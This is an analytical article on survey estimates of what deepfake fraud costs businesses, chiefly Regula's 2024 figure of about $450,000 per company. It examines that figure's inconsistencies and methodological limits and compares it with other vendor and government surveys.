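# Survey estimates of what deepfake fraud costs a business

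## Deepfake fraud against companies and Regula's 2024 survey

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to imitate a real person or invent a convincing one. Deepfake fraud uses deepfakes to deceive people or identity checks. Companies that sell protection against it publish survey estimates of what it costs. Regula's press release *Deepfake Fraud Costs the Financial Sector an Average of $600,000* (2024) gives the best known of these, an average loss of about $450,000 per company, and about $603,000 in financial services. Regula makes forensic devices and sells software that checks identity documents and faces.

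One of the two main ways criminals use deepfakes against firms is to impersonate an executive and ask an employee for money. The standard example is the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25 million in Hong Kong. According to IBM's *Are successful deepfake scams more common than we realize?*, an employee joined a video call with a fake finance chief and then sent HK$200 million. In another case, reported in Fortune's *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (2026), scammers set up a WhatsApp account with the photo of an advertising company's chief executive, staged a Microsoft Teams call with a voice clone trained on YouTube footage, and asked a senior executive to fund a new venture. The executive refused, and the firm lost nothing.

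The other way is to defeat a remote identity check. Many banks and crypto platforms let new customers prove their identity on camera. According to Regula's 2025 report *The Future of Identity Verification*, fraudsters show these systems AI-generated faces or videos, pass the check as customers who do not exist, and use the resulting "clean" accounts to move or hide money. The bank may lose nothing that day but face fines or compensation later, and someone has to estimate those costs. Regula's products address this second kind of fraud.

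Any cost figure needs a unit. *Loss per company* is the total one firm says it lost over a period, often 12 months, while *loss per incident* is what one fraud event cost. A bank that suffers nine frauds of $50,000 each has a loss per company of $450,000 and a loss per incident of $50,000. The figure also needs a *base*, which is the group of respondents used to calculate the percentage or average. If half the firms in a survey lost $450,000 each and the other half lost nothing, the average loss is $450,000 when the base is firms with losses and $225,000 when it is all firms.

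Regula's average is per company, as the full headline of its release states, so the average per incident could be much lower. *Identity Fraud Statistics* (Patishman, 2023), an article by the Regula executive in charge of identity verification, reported an average of more than 30 identity fraud cases per large company in 2022 and 10 per small business. Those cases include forged documents and other old methods, so the number of deepfake frauds per company remains unknown.

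### How Regula ran the survey

Regula commissioned the survey from Sapio Research, a British market research agency, which ran it online in August 2024. The respondents were 575 "business decision-makers" in Germany, Mexico, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They worked in financial services (traditional banking and fintech), crypto, technology, telecommunications, aviation, healthcare and law enforcement, though the last is a slightly odd inclusion in a survey of business losses.

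*The Future of Fakes* (2024), Regula's webinar page on the results, says Sapio has access to over 149 million people in 130 countries. The size of this recruitment pool doesn't show how Sapio chose these 575 respondents or how many people declined. Regula's public descriptions also omit the number of respondents from each country and sector. An even split would give 115 per country and about 82 per sector, so 23% of financial firms would be about 19 respondents.

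Regula (2024) offers the full report only through a download form, and the company's openly available releases and articles do not reproduce the questionnaire. So a reader cannot tell what Sapio asked respondents to count as a deepfake loss, or which respondents got the question. The period the losses cover is also uncertain. *The Impact of Deepfake Fraud* (Patishman, 2024), the fullest open account of the results, gives "the past 12 months" as the period for the share of firms that encountered identity fraud, but gives no period for the losses. It also reports the losses in bands, such as $250,000 to $499,999, and someone had to turn those bands into an average.

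### Losses by sector, country and size

The averages that Regula released are these:

| Group | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| All respondents | about $450,000 |
| Financial services | over $603,000 |
| Fintech (within financial services) | $637,000 |
| Traditional banking (within financial services) | $570,000 |
| Crypto | about $440,000 |
| Mexico | $627,000 |
| Singapore | $577,000 |
| United States | $438,000 |
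| Germany | $394,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | $379,000 |

The crypto figure is from a later release, Regula's *Deepfake Attacks Are Winning in Crypto* (2024). CryptoSlate's *Crypto firms among top targets of audio and video deepfake attacks* reports that crypto ranked third of the seven sectors, behind financial services and telecoms. Since crypto is slightly below the overall average, only the two sectors ranked ahead of it can be above that average. For a firm in healthcare or aviation, $450,000 is therefore higher than the average for its own sector.

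The country figures are harder to interpret. In Regula's *Deepfake Fraud Doubles Down* (2024), the first release on the survey, Mexico had the smallest share of firms that encountered deepfakes (35% for video, 38% for audio) but the highest average loss. The Emirates had the largest share for video, at 56%, and the lowest average loss. Deepfake fraud may be rarer in Mexico but much more expensive per case. Mexican respondents may also have had other frauds in mind, since 70% of them had encountered forged documents, the highest share in any country. But Singapore doesn't fit the second explanation, because it had the lowest share for forged documents (43%) and the second-highest average loss. With roughly a hundred firms per country, a few very large answers might determine the ranking by loss.

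Reported losses tended to rise with company size, as one would expect. Patishman reported that 34% of organisations with up to 100 employees put their losses at $99,000 or less, compared with 11% of companies with over 10,000 employees. Among large enterprises, 26% reported losses of more than $1 million. Large organisations were also more likely to have encountered audio deepfakes, at 57% of those with 1,000 or more employees compared with 32% of the smallest group. The average loss across all firms therefore depends heavily on how many large ones Sapio recruited, and Regula has not published that breakdown.

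In Regula's *Nearly Half of Businesses Lack Strong Confidence in Deepfake Detection* (2024), companies that built their own identity verification systems lost an average of $515,000, while those that used ready-made systems, which Regula sells, lost an average of $444,000. Regula presented this as evidence that tackling deepfakes in-house "can backfire". But large companies are presumably more likely to build their own systems, and they reported larger losses whichever kind they used. The release doesn't compare firms of similar size, so the $71,000 gap is weak evidence about the systems themselves.

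Respondents had more in mind than stolen money. The top three expenses they named were reputational damage, business disruption, and penalties or fines. Patishman broke these down by sector:

- Reputational risk was the main concern in telecoms (51%) and financial services (44%).
- Half of IT companies named business disruption as the biggest risk.
- In banking, 38% cited penalties and fines.
- In aviation, 38% cited the loss of current or potential clients.

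HackerNoon's *Over One Third of Crypto Companies Lose More Than $500,000* lists three costs cited by crypto firms: legal expenses (35%), penalties (33%) and reputational risk (27%). Patishman added that the losses "may include" compensation to defrauded customers, and pointed to a proposed framework in Singapore that could make banks and telecoms firms pay it.

This makes the $450,000 a different sort of number from Arup's $25 million, which was lost through bank transfers and can be counted exactly. Any reputational damage included in the $450,000 is the respondents' own estimate, made from memory in an online form. We would also need the questionnaire to know whether they included such costs in their totals.

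### Where Regula's statements conflict

In its October release, Regula reported that 92% of businesses had losses of "up to $450,000" and, in the next sentence, that 10% of organisations lost more than $1 million. These figures cannot both be true as written. If 92% lost no more than $450,000, at most 8% could have lost more than $1 million.

The 92% figure is the most likely source of the error. Two weeks later, Patishman used the same percentage for a different measure, the share of businesses that had experienced identity fraud of any kind in the past 12 months. Someone at Regula appears to have combined that share with the average loss in a sentence that neither number supports.

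Regula's release and Patishman's article differ on how many businesses avoided losses. In the release, Regula stated that only 6% of businesses "report having avoided financial losses from these attacks". In the article, Patishman wrote that no respondents reported avoiding financial losses from deepfake fraud. Six per cent of 575 is about 35 firms, so rounding can't explain the difference.

Both statements are also hard to reconcile with the number of firms that encountered deepfakes. Regula reported 49% for audio and 49% for video. The share that encountered either kind could be anywhere from 49%, if the same firms encountered both, to 98%, if no firm did, but Regula said that "every second business" had reported deepfake fraud. By that description, about half of the 575 had no deepfake fraud to lose money on, so it is unclear why none of them reported a loss of zero.

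Sapio may have asked only firms that had encountered a deepfake about their losses. The $450,000 average would then cover about half the sample, and the average over all 575 firms would be nearer $225,000. Or Sapio may have asked every firm that had encountered identity fraud, and many answered for identity fraud as a whole. This second reading is a guess, but it explains more of the numbers: 92% encountered some fraud and gave a loss, 6% encountered none, and 2% did not know. It also fits Regula's crypto release, which attributes a $440,000 loss to "advanced fraud techniques like deepfakes". If the guess is right, the $450,000 includes losses from other kinds of identity fraud.

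The statements about banks also conflict. Patishman wrote that "most respondents in Banking" estimated losses above $1 million, but the table in the same article and the release both give 23% for financial services as a whole. Patishman probably meant that this was the most common answer among banks, because "most" cannot mean "more than half" here. The averages for fintech ($637,000), banking ($570,000) and the two together ($603,000) fit only if the sector divides almost equally between banks and fintech firms. If more than half of the banks had lost over $1 million, then over 25% of the whole sector would have done so, even if no fintech firm had. In the copy of the release on Business Wire, Regula captioned the chart with "nearly a quarter of Fintech organizations", while the text refers to the finance sector.

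The errors look like the result of writing up a spreadsheet in a hurry, and they don't show that Sapio collected the answers badly. But they affect the points a reader most needs (who answered, about what, and how many lost nothing), and readers can't correct them from the public material.

### The claimed rise from $230,000

Regula's October release compared the new average with one from its 2022 research, which had put the average cost of identity fraud at around $230,000, "almost half the current figure". The company called this a sharp increase in just two years.

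The older number covers identity fraud in general, including forged documents and stolen identities. In principle this helps Regula's case, because deepfake fraud against identity checks is only one part of identity fraud. If that part alone now costs $450,000, identity fraud as a whole must cost more, and the true rise is steeper than the release claims. This argument works only if respondents in 2024 separated deepfakes from other identity fraud, and whether they did is in doubt.

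A second difficulty is that the comparison may mix medians with means. Regula's *Global Survey* (2023), the release on the earlier survey's costs, gives medians: over $310,000 for banks, around $120,000 for fintech firms, and up to $240,000 across all sectors. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The 2024 figures for banks and fintech firms are means, the total divided by the number of firms, and a few very large losses can pull a mean far above the median. Regula has not explained where the $230,000 came from. It is close to the $240,000 median, and the company does not always distinguish medians from averages. Patishman had already described the banks' $310,000 median as "average losses". If the $230,000 is a median too, some of the doubling, possibly much of it, comes from the change of statistic.

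The results for fintech give some reason to suspect this. If we compare them the way Regula compares the totals, fintech losses rise from $120,000 to $637,000, more than fivefold, while bank losses rise from $310,000 to $570,000. Fintech losses go from well below those of banks to above them in under two years. That could have happened, but a few very large fintech losses in a small sample would produce the same figures.

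The respondents also changed. For the earlier survey, Sapio questioned 1,069 people who made decisions on fraud detection and prevention, in December 2022 and January 2023. They came from eight countries. The 2024 survey dropped Australia, France, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and added Singapore and three sectors: crypto, healthcare and law enforcement. According to a note on Regula's *Cost of Identity Fraud to Financial Organizations*, an infographic from the earlier survey, the respondents included organisations that already used identity verification products.

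Adding Singapore to the survey explains little of the rise. The unweighted average of the five country figures for 2024 is $483,000, and without Singapore it is about $460,000. The effect of dropping four other countries is unknown, because no 2024 figures exist for them.

Regula knew that the two samples differed. In a footnote to its September release, it explained that it had aligned the 2024 data with the 2022 group before comparing the share of firms that had encountered deepfakes, which only changed the 2024 figure from 50% to 49%. The October release has no such footnote for the losses. Patishman described the 2024 survey as having "a larger sample size", although Regula's releases give 575 respondents for 2024 and 1,069 for the previous survey. Losses may well have grown between the two surveys, but these two figures cannot show by how much.

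### Regula's later surveys

Regula has surveyed companies twice more, without publishing a new average. In 2025 it switched to another agency, Censuswide, which questioned 567 decision-makers in fraud prevention and financial crime in the United States, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore between March and July. According to Regula's *Deepfakes Already Hitting Businesses as Often as Traditional Fraud*, 33% of them reported deepfake fraud, compared with half in 2024. This difference is weak evidence of a decline, because the agency and the countries had changed. The 2025 results also list deepfakes beside similar categories such as "identity spoofing" and "biometric fraud", which some respondents may have chosen instead. However, Mexico, which had a low share in 2024, was no longer in the sample, and that alone should have raised the percentage.

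The 2025 release's two findings about money are that deepfakes had hit 40% of companies with more than $1 million in fraud losses, and that deepfakes and synthetic identities were the leading kind of fraud among companies that lost more than $5 million. Both thresholds include losses from all types of fraud, so neither finding shows how much of the money was lost to deepfakes. The list of key numbers at the front of the 2025 report doesn't include an average deepfake loss either. In December 2025, *2025 Identity Fraud by Numbers* (Patishman, 2025) still cited the 2024 survey for the share of companies that deepfakes had affected.

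Sapio also conducted the next survey, in March 2026, with 850 respondents in seven markets. Regula's *Identity Fraud Doesn’t Look Fake Anymore* (2026), released that June, covers the threats that worry companies, including AI agents that act on behalf of users. It contains no loss figure, so the August 2024 survey is the latest for which Regula has publicly released an average loss.

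## How survey answers become an average loss

To produce an average like Regula's $450,000, an agency invites people to take a survey, screens them, asks about their firms' losses, turns the answers into numbers and calculates a mean. Each step can introduce errors that raise or lower the average.

### Who answers

Business surveys of this kind usually rely on an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small reward. This is quick and cheap, but the respondents are not a random sample of all firms. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, lists common faults of such surveys in the technical report for its own *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). One is that they focus on larger organisations with IT or security specialists, and these organisations' larger losses push the average up.

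Victims may also be more likely than other people to answer a survey about the crime. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows that this can greatly inflate the apparent rate of a rare crime. If 50% of victims respond but only 10% of other people do, a crime with a true rate of 1% appears to have a rate of almost 5%. The distortion is proportionally smaller for common crimes, but it remains. At the same response rates, if one in six firms had encountered deepfakes, a survey would put the share at half, as Regula's did.

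If victims are more likely than other firms to answer a survey, the average loss over all firms comes out too high. The average over victims alone is skewed only if the worst-hit victims respond more or less often than other victims. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suspects that they respond less often, which would lower the average, but it has no direct evidence of this.

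Panel members typically qualify by stating their job, and someone who wants the reward can falsely claim to be a decision-maker. Others click through without reading the questions. Ipsos, which conducts the UK survey, asks for job titles and checks its few online interviews for people who answer too quickly or give the same answer to every question. Sapio may well do something similar, but such checks can't verify a reported loss.

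False answers distort a survey most when few respondents have anything true to report. Florêncio and Herley pointed out that if 1% of people are victims and another 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported cases could be invented. This is less of a problem for Regula's survey, because far more than 1% of firms encountered deepfakes, but false answers can still change the average. If 17 of the 575 respondents (3%) had lost nothing but claimed $3 million each, they would add about $89,000 to it. If 17 others hid losses of $100,000 each, they would lower it by only about $3,000. Reported losses can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so exaggeration outweighs concealment unless the firms hiding losses have very large ones.

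### What respondents are asked and what they know

A loss question should specify the period, the kinds of fraud, and whether to report the firm's total loss or the loss from one incident. When the wording is vague, people include losses that don't belong. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one respondent tried to report a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property". The FTC discarded two answers from that survey, one because it wasn't identity theft. According to Florêncio and Herley, including both would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate, tripling it. Respondents to a deepfake survey could likewise inflate the total by including losses from a forged passport or an ordinary phishing email, or losses from before the period.

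Even with clear wording, the respondent may not know the answer. A manager who runs identity checks sees suspicious applications but may not know what the finance department wrote off a year later or what the bank recovered. DSIT reports that organisations have no consistent framework for tracking the cost of cyber incidents and that many don't track it at all. It now calls its survey figures "perceived" costs. In the interviews for DSIT's 2026 results, organisations that did measure costs usually counted staff time or insurance and little else. These gaps can make the total too low or too high, since a respondent may forget the legal bills or the money recovered.

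Firms find it even harder to know whether AI was involved. A fraudster who passes an identity check doesn't reveal how the face on the screen was made, and a phone call with a cloned voice may not be recorded. A firm will report too little deepfake fraud if it misses deepfakes, or too much if it blames them for ordinary impersonation. Regula's results suggest that the answer depends on who fills in the survey. Patishman reported that 76% of owners were confident their business could detect deepfakes, compared with 47% of managers.

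Soft costs such as reputational damage add a guess to the total. Suppose an employee sends fraudsters $60,000, the firm spends $40,000 on lawyers and staff time, and a manager guesses that bad publicity cost another $200,000 in business. The total is $300,000, so the manager ticks "$250,000 to $499,999", and an analyst who uses midpoints records $375,000. Had the manager counted only the stolen money, he or she would have ticked the lowest band, and the analyst would have recorded $50,000. Leaving out soft costs would understate the harm to the firm, because losing customers costs it money. But some of those customers go to a competitor, and Riek, Böhme and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime*, warn that many losses to firms are not losses to society.

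Firms also have reasons to hide losses. Riek and colleagues note that firms worry about their reputation, and cite a 2013 UK report in which only 2% of businesses said they reported online crime to the police. But this worry is probably not the main reason firms stay silent. Among UK businesses that didn't report their most disruptive breach, 72% told DSIT that it wasn't significant enough to report. An anonymous survey should reduce the fear of publicity, but firms still can't report frauds they never noticed.

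### From loss bands to a mean

Few people can give an exact sum, so many surveys offer loss bands. To get a mean, the analyst assigns each band a single value, usually its midpoint, multiplies that value by the share of respondents in the band, and adds up the results:

mean = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₖvₖ

Here p is a band's share of respondents, v is its assigned value and k is the number of bands. The table below applies this to Regula's five bands. Regula published overall shares for the third band (28%) and the top band (10%). The other three are guesses, so the split is only an illustration.

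| Loss band | Share (illustrative) | Assigned value | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $99,999 | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | 24% | $175,000 | $42,000 |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | 28% | $375,000 | $105,000 |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 18% | $750,000 | $135,000 |
| More than $1 million | 10% | no midpoint | depends on the value chosen |

The first four bands contribute $292,000 to the mean. The top band has no upper limit, so the analyst has to choose a value for it. The mean is $417,000 if that value is $1.25 million, $592,000 if it is $3 million and $792,000 if it is $5 million. The same answers can therefore produce averages that differ by almost a factor of two.

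Researchers who estimate average incomes from bands have the same problem with the richest households. A traditional solution, as von Hippel, Hunter and Drown explain in *Better estimates from binned income data* (2017), is to assume that the top two bands follow a Pareto distribution, a curve often used for quantities such as wealth where a few cases are enormous. The number α describes how quickly the curve falls off, and the analyst estimates it from the shares in the two bands:

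α = ln((share in top band + share in next band) / share in top band) / ln(floor of top band / floor of next band)

With the illustrative shares, α is ln(2.8) / ln(2), or about 1.49. The mean of the top band is its floor times α/(α − 1), or $3.06 million, which makes the overall average $598,000. The authors prefer a more cautious value, the harmonic mean, which is the floor times (1 + 1/α). This gives $1.67 million for the top band and an overall average of $459,000.

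They prefer it because the ordinary mean grows without limit as α approaches 1. In small samples it can be infinite, as von Hippel, Scarpino and Holas found in *Robust estimation of inequality from binned incomes* (2014). With Regula's bands, this happens whenever the top band holds at least as many firms as the band below it. In financial services, 23% of firms were in the top band, so the ordinary mean is unusable if 23% or fewer were in the band below.

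An analyst who knows the average can also work backwards, subtracting the lower bands' losses from the total to find the average loss in the top band. With the illustrative split, an overall average of $450,000 implies about $1.58 million per firm in the top band. Regula has not explained how it or Sapio handled the top band. Respondents may have entered exact sums that Regula grouped afterwards, in which case calculating the average would not have required assigning a value to each band.

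Midpoints cause a smaller error in the lower bands. DSIT found over the years that exact answers cluster towards the bottom of each band, so midpoints slightly overstate the cost. For its main cost question, it therefore replaces each banded answer with the average of the exact answers in that band. It has too few answers to do this for cyber crime, so it uses midpoints there and values the top band at its floor, which lowers the result. The same method would give $392,000 for the table above.

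If the form had no box for zero, firms that lost nothing may have ticked the lowest band. This would have little effect on the mean, since that whole band contributes only $10,000 here, but it would matter much more for any claim about how many firms lost money.

### Heavy tails and small groups

Fraud losses have a heavy tail, meaning a few very large losses make up much of the total. One loss of $25.6 million, about the size of Arup's, adds about $44,500 to the mean across 575 firms if the respondent gives the exact sum. In a sector of about 82 firms, it would add $312,000. In a survey that uses bands, it would count the same as any other answer above $1 million. Bands therefore limit the effect of one absurd answer, but they also hide the size of a real, very large loss.

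Florêncio and Herley showed that heavy tails make survey averages unreliable even when everyone tells the truth. They simulated 100 surveys, each with 1,000 people drawn at random from a distribution as unequal as US wealth, and the averages varied widely. Real surveys looked worse. A 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner found a mean loss of $857 and a median of $200. Among complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that reported a loss and went to law enforcement, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575. The FTC's estimate of what identity theft cost in total fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion two years later, then rose to $54 billion in 2008, and changes in crime alone can hardly explain such large swings.

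Estimates for small groups are less certain. In a random sample of 82 firms, a result of 23% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true share could be from 14% to 32%. The margin for an average loss depends on how large the top losses are. With the illustrative split, it is about $78,000 either way if the top band is set at $1.25 million, and about $181,000 if it is set at $3 million. Regula's average for financial services is about $153,000 above its overall average. That gap exceeds the first margin but not the second, so chance could explain it if the largest losses were big enough. These margins assume a random sample, so they leave out any error from the panel.

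To deal with heavy tails in household wealth, the US Federal Reserve adds a separate sample of very rich households to its survey. In the version that Florêncio and Herley describe, it interviewed 3,824 ordinary households and 438 very rich ones. A deepfake survey could add a separate sample of large banks, where the biggest losses are likely to be.

### The debate since 2011

Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the findings of cybercrime surveys. They advised readers to discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. For 2024, Regula published a mean and the share of respondents in a few of the loss bands, which is better than a mean alone but not enough to work out how concentrated the losses are.

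Their criticism applies only partly to Regula's survey. They mostly studied surveys of consumers, in which only a few per cent of respondents were victims and the researchers scaled the answers up to a whole country. One survey of 4,000 people included about three phishing victims. Regula had far more firms with something to report, and its $450,000 is not a national total. But its answers are just as hard to verify, and losses probably vary even more among firms than among consumers, because firms differ so much in size.

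Few researchers defended the loss figures. Adam Shostack, a colleague at Microsoft who had already called security surveys too flawed to serve as evidence, wanted to "carve out, perhaps, a small exception" in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). The UK Ministry of Defence requested the study that became *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) after doubts arose about inflated estimates. The study separates direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence. Its lead author, Ross Anderson, later suggested spending the money on police instead of measurement. Cobb (2015) started from that remark to review whether the industry should stop relying on surveys.

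Surveys have been better at measuring how common cybercrime is than at measuring what it costs. Anderson's group wrote in the abstract of their 2019 follow-up that multiple surveys of victims had established that about half of all property crime was now online (quoted in Schneier on Security, *The Cost of Cybercrime*, 2019). One extreme answer can change an average loss much more than a single yes or no can change the share of respondents who report being victims.

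Better sampling doesn't remove the few very large losses that pull up the average. Riek and colleagues designed a survey to fix the faults of earlier ones, with separate questions for each type of crime and cost, and used it on representative samples in six European countries. They still found losses so skewed that the mean risked overstating the typical cost. They also cite a US survey of identity theft with more than 60,000 respondents, in which victims' mean loss was $1,343 and their median loss was $300.

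### The UK government's survey

DSIT's survey uses a more careful method. Ipsos draws businesses at random from a commercial database, calls each one repeatedly, sometimes seven times or more, and asks for the person most responsible for cyber security. For the latest edition, it interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, 96% of them by phone, and weighted the results to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. Only 7% of the businesses it tried took part, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible records. Even with random selection, refusals could therefore bias the results substantially.

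The survey has separate questions on the short-term costs, long-term costs, staff time and indirect costs of the most disruptive breach in the past 12 months. Interviewers query unusually high or low answers on the spot. Afterwards the researchers listened to the recordings of five suspicious answers and changed the data for two firms. For one, they replaced the number of attacks, which they couldn't verify, with "don't know". For the other, a large business with a very costly attack, they raised the figures because the form had capped its answers.

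The costs are far smaller than Regula's. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, the median cost of the worst one was £0, and 95% of cases cost £4,000 or less. Half of these businesses reported no cost, whereas Patishman found no such firm in Regula's survey. The category closest to deepfake fraud is "cyber-facilitated fraud", in which a breach or attack leads to fraud. It affected 3% of businesses, with a median cost of £110, or £500 among those that lost anything.

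Much of the gap comes from who the surveys cover. About 97% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than 50, while Regula's sample included many large firms in sectors that attract fraud. The surveys also report different statistics. The previous edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), gave a mean of £3,550 for businesses with any cost from their most disruptive breach. DSIT dropped the mean in 2026 because the costs are so skewed that it isn't "a robust statistical indicator", and because a few organisations could account for most of the total and become identifiable. DSIT also advises against scaling its cost figures up to the whole economy.

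A survey of mostly small firms will rarely include the largest frauds. Only 7% of the businesses Ipsos interviewed had 250 or more employees, and DSIT acknowledges that its headline figures don't always reflect extreme costs. In a separate interview, a large travel company described a phone scam in which the criminals had researched their target for 12 months and nearly stole half a million pounds.

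## Other surveys, forecasts and reported losses

Several other companies have estimated the cost of deepfake fraud, and their results seem to contradict Regula's average of about $450,000 per company. In one survey, most respondents put the cost of a single incident below $25,000. In another, a quarter of the affected firms put the cost at $1 million or more. Much of this spread comes from differences in what was counted.

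### IRONSCALES: a yearly total quoted per incident

IRONSCALES's *Beyond Detection* (2025) is the easiest of these surveys to check because the company, which sells email security, published its loss question. Censuswide, the agency that Regula also hired in 2025, surveyed 500 IT and security professionals for it that September. All were managers or more senior staff at US companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. Of the respondents, 85% said their organisation had experienced a deepfake-related incident in the past 12 months, over 40% reported three or more, and 55% reported losing money.

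Censuswide then asked the 55% whose firms had lost money, about 275 people, how much their organisation had lost to "deepfake or AI voice fraud in the past 12 months". They chose from ten loss bands, and the mean loss per company was just over $280,000. If the other 45% lost nothing, the average over all 500 firms is about $154,000.

Later in the same report, IRONSCALES writes of average losses "exceeding $280,000 per incident". That would be true only if each losing firm had a single incident. A firm that lost $280,000 in three equally costly incidents lost about $93,000 in each. IRONSCALES's published results don't allow a better estimate, because they give the number of incidents only in ranges and don't show losses for each range. The average also depends on whether stopped attacks count as incidents. A firm that stops four attacks and loses $280,000 to a fifth has lost $56,000 per attack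 but $280,000 per successful attack. *What deepfake fraud actually costs businesses*, an article by Veriff, another identity verification company, also presents a per-company average as a per-incident one, citing Regula's figure under the heading "Why the average incident is so expensive".

IRONSCALES also uses a very broad definition. Its "deepfake-related incidents" include basic image alterations and doctored emails, and its examples of manipulated images include altered documents and fake profile pictures. Email attacks and static images were the most common types, at 59% each. The loss question has narrower wording. But the survey's first question already described deepfake threats as "image, video, voice, email", so some respondents probably included losses from fairly ordinary phishing.

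The average is at least consistent with the published bands, even without enormous losses at the top. About 39% of losing firms lost less than $100,000, 42% lost between $100,000 and $500,000, and 19% lost more. If 5% of losing firms were in the top band, valuing their losses at the band's $1 million floor and all other losses at the midpoints of their bands gives a mean of roughly $290,000. This assumes the 42% is split evenly between the two bands in that range.

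The IRONSCALES figure is more than a third below the $438,000 that Regula reported for the United States. IRONSCALES left out small firms and firms without losses, used a broad definition and asked a year later, all of which would be expected to make its figure higher than Regula's. Regula's respondents may have included soft costs such as reputational damage, or a few very large answers may have raised the average.

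### Pindrop, Modulate and KPMG Canada

Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices, reported higher losses in September 2026. It surveyed over 250 US security leaders, and 74% said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake attack in the past year. Nearly half of the affected organisations reported total costs of at least $500,000, and about a quarter reported at least $1 million (Pogorelec, 2026, *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*). Those shares imply a mean cost of at least about $370,000 per affected organisation, even if the others lost nothing.

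Press accounts are inconsistent about whether the reported losses are per incident or across all incidents. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, first writes that attacks cost a quarter of affected firms over $1 million "in total", but later attributes the same losses to "a single incident". Pogorelec's phrase "total costs" could mean all incidents added together or all types of cost from one incident. The unit is best treated as unknown until Pindrop's question is available.

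Among firms that had an incident, nearly half of those in Pindrop's survey reported losses of $500,000 or more, compared with about 12% in the IRONSCALES survey. Pindrop's figures include remediation and staff time as well as direct losses. Pogorelec also reports that 49% of affected organisations suffered follow-on cyberattacks, including ransomware. If respondents counted the clean-up after a ransomware attack, their totals include much more than money sent to an impostor.

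Modulate, which sells voice fraud detection, asked directly about the cost of one incident. It ran the survey with the trade publication Banking Dive, and Modulate (2026) announced the results in January. Modulate's *The State of Voice-Based Fraud* gives this breakdown of the average cost per incident:

| Average cost per incident | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 4% |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 19% |
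| $5,001 to $25,000 | 53% |
| $25,001 to $100,000 | 17% |
| Over $100,000 | 1% |
| Varies or unsure | 8% |

Modulate's download page for *The State of Voice Based Fraud 2026* describes the respondents as over 150 leaders in finance and online retail. It summarizes the main result as 53% of respondents giving a cost of "$5K–$25K+", but the plus sign is misleading because the 53% excludes the 18% who gave higher costs.

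The band midpoints give a mean loss of about $21,000 per incident, excluding unsure respondents and valuing the top band at $100,000. A firm with 13 incidents in a year would lose about $280,000, so Modulate's result and IRONSCALES's could both be right. However, Modulate's figure covers all voice fraud, including calls from people using their own voices. Contact centres may face many small frauds against customer accounts, while someone impersonating a finance chief usually wants one large transfer.

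Modulate's results also suggest that staff time explains little of the high costs Pindrop reported. One in five organisations spent up to 500 hours investigating voice fraud in 2025. Even at $100 an hour, 500 hours would cost $50,000.

KPMG Canada measured losses as a share of profit. In February 2026 it surveyed owners and senior executives at 251 Canadian companies with annual revenue of at least $50 million, and 72% said their company had lost between 1% and 5% of its profits to AI-powered fraud in the past 12 months. This is a loss per company, but it can't be converted to dollars without knowing the companies' profits. For example, a company with revenue of $300 million and a 10% profit margin would have lost between $300,000 and $1.5 million at those rates.

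KPMG's 72% covers all AI-enabled fraud, not only deepfakes. The most common type was AI-generated phishing (60%), followed by deepfake or manipulated documents (39%) and calls with an executive's cloned voice (24%). KPMG's summary also doesn't make clear whether the 72% is a share of all respondents or only of those that had experienced such fraud. The result suggests that executives consider the losses substantial, but it is not an alternative to the dollar averages.

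The table compares the surveys that asked about losses. The dates are those of the fieldwork, or of publication for Modulate and Pindrop.

| Publisher | Date | Sample | Unit | Base | Costs included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | August 2024 | 575 decision-makers in five countries | Loss per company, period unclear | Unclear | Unclear, may include reputational damage and fines | Mean about $450,000 |
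| IRONSCALES | September 2025 | 500 IT and security professionals at US firms with 1,000 to 10,000 employees | Loss per company, 12 months | Firms that lost money | Money lost, not defined further | Mean over $280,000 |
| Modulate | January 2026 | Over 150 leaders in finance and online retail | Loss per incident, all voice fraud | All respondents | Not stated | 53% at $5,001 to $25,000 |
| KPMG Canada | February 2026 | 251 Canadian companies | Loss per company, 12 months, as a share of profit | Unclear | Not stated | 72% lost 1% to 5% of profit |
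| Pindrop | September 2026 | Over 250 US security leaders | Unclear | Firms that had or suspected an attack | Direct losses, remediation and staff time | Nearly half at $500,000 or more |

### Deloitte's poll and forecast

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, has published two well-known figures on deepfake fraud, neither of which is a loss per company. One is the 25.9% of executives polled during a May 2024 webcast who reported at least one deepfake incident aimed at their organisation's financial and accounting data in the past year. *Half of Executives Expect More Deepfake Attacks on Financial and Accounting Data* (2024) splits this into 15.1% who reported one incident and 10.8% who reported more than one.

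In Deloitte's *Generative AI and the fight for trust* (2024), another 36.8% answered "don't know" or "not applicable". Excluding them raises the share with an incident to 41%. The poll had no question about the amount lost, and some incidents may have cost nothing. The respondents chose to watch a webcast on generative AI and trust, so they are unlikely to represent companies in general.

The other figure is a forecast by Deloitte's Center for Financial Services that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its analysts gave each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's complaint data a "generative AI fraud risk" score. They then assigned each type a growth rate up to 2027 under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for criminals' use of AI. The method note doesn't include the scores or growth rates, which are based on past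 trends and the judgement of Deloitte's own fraud specialists.

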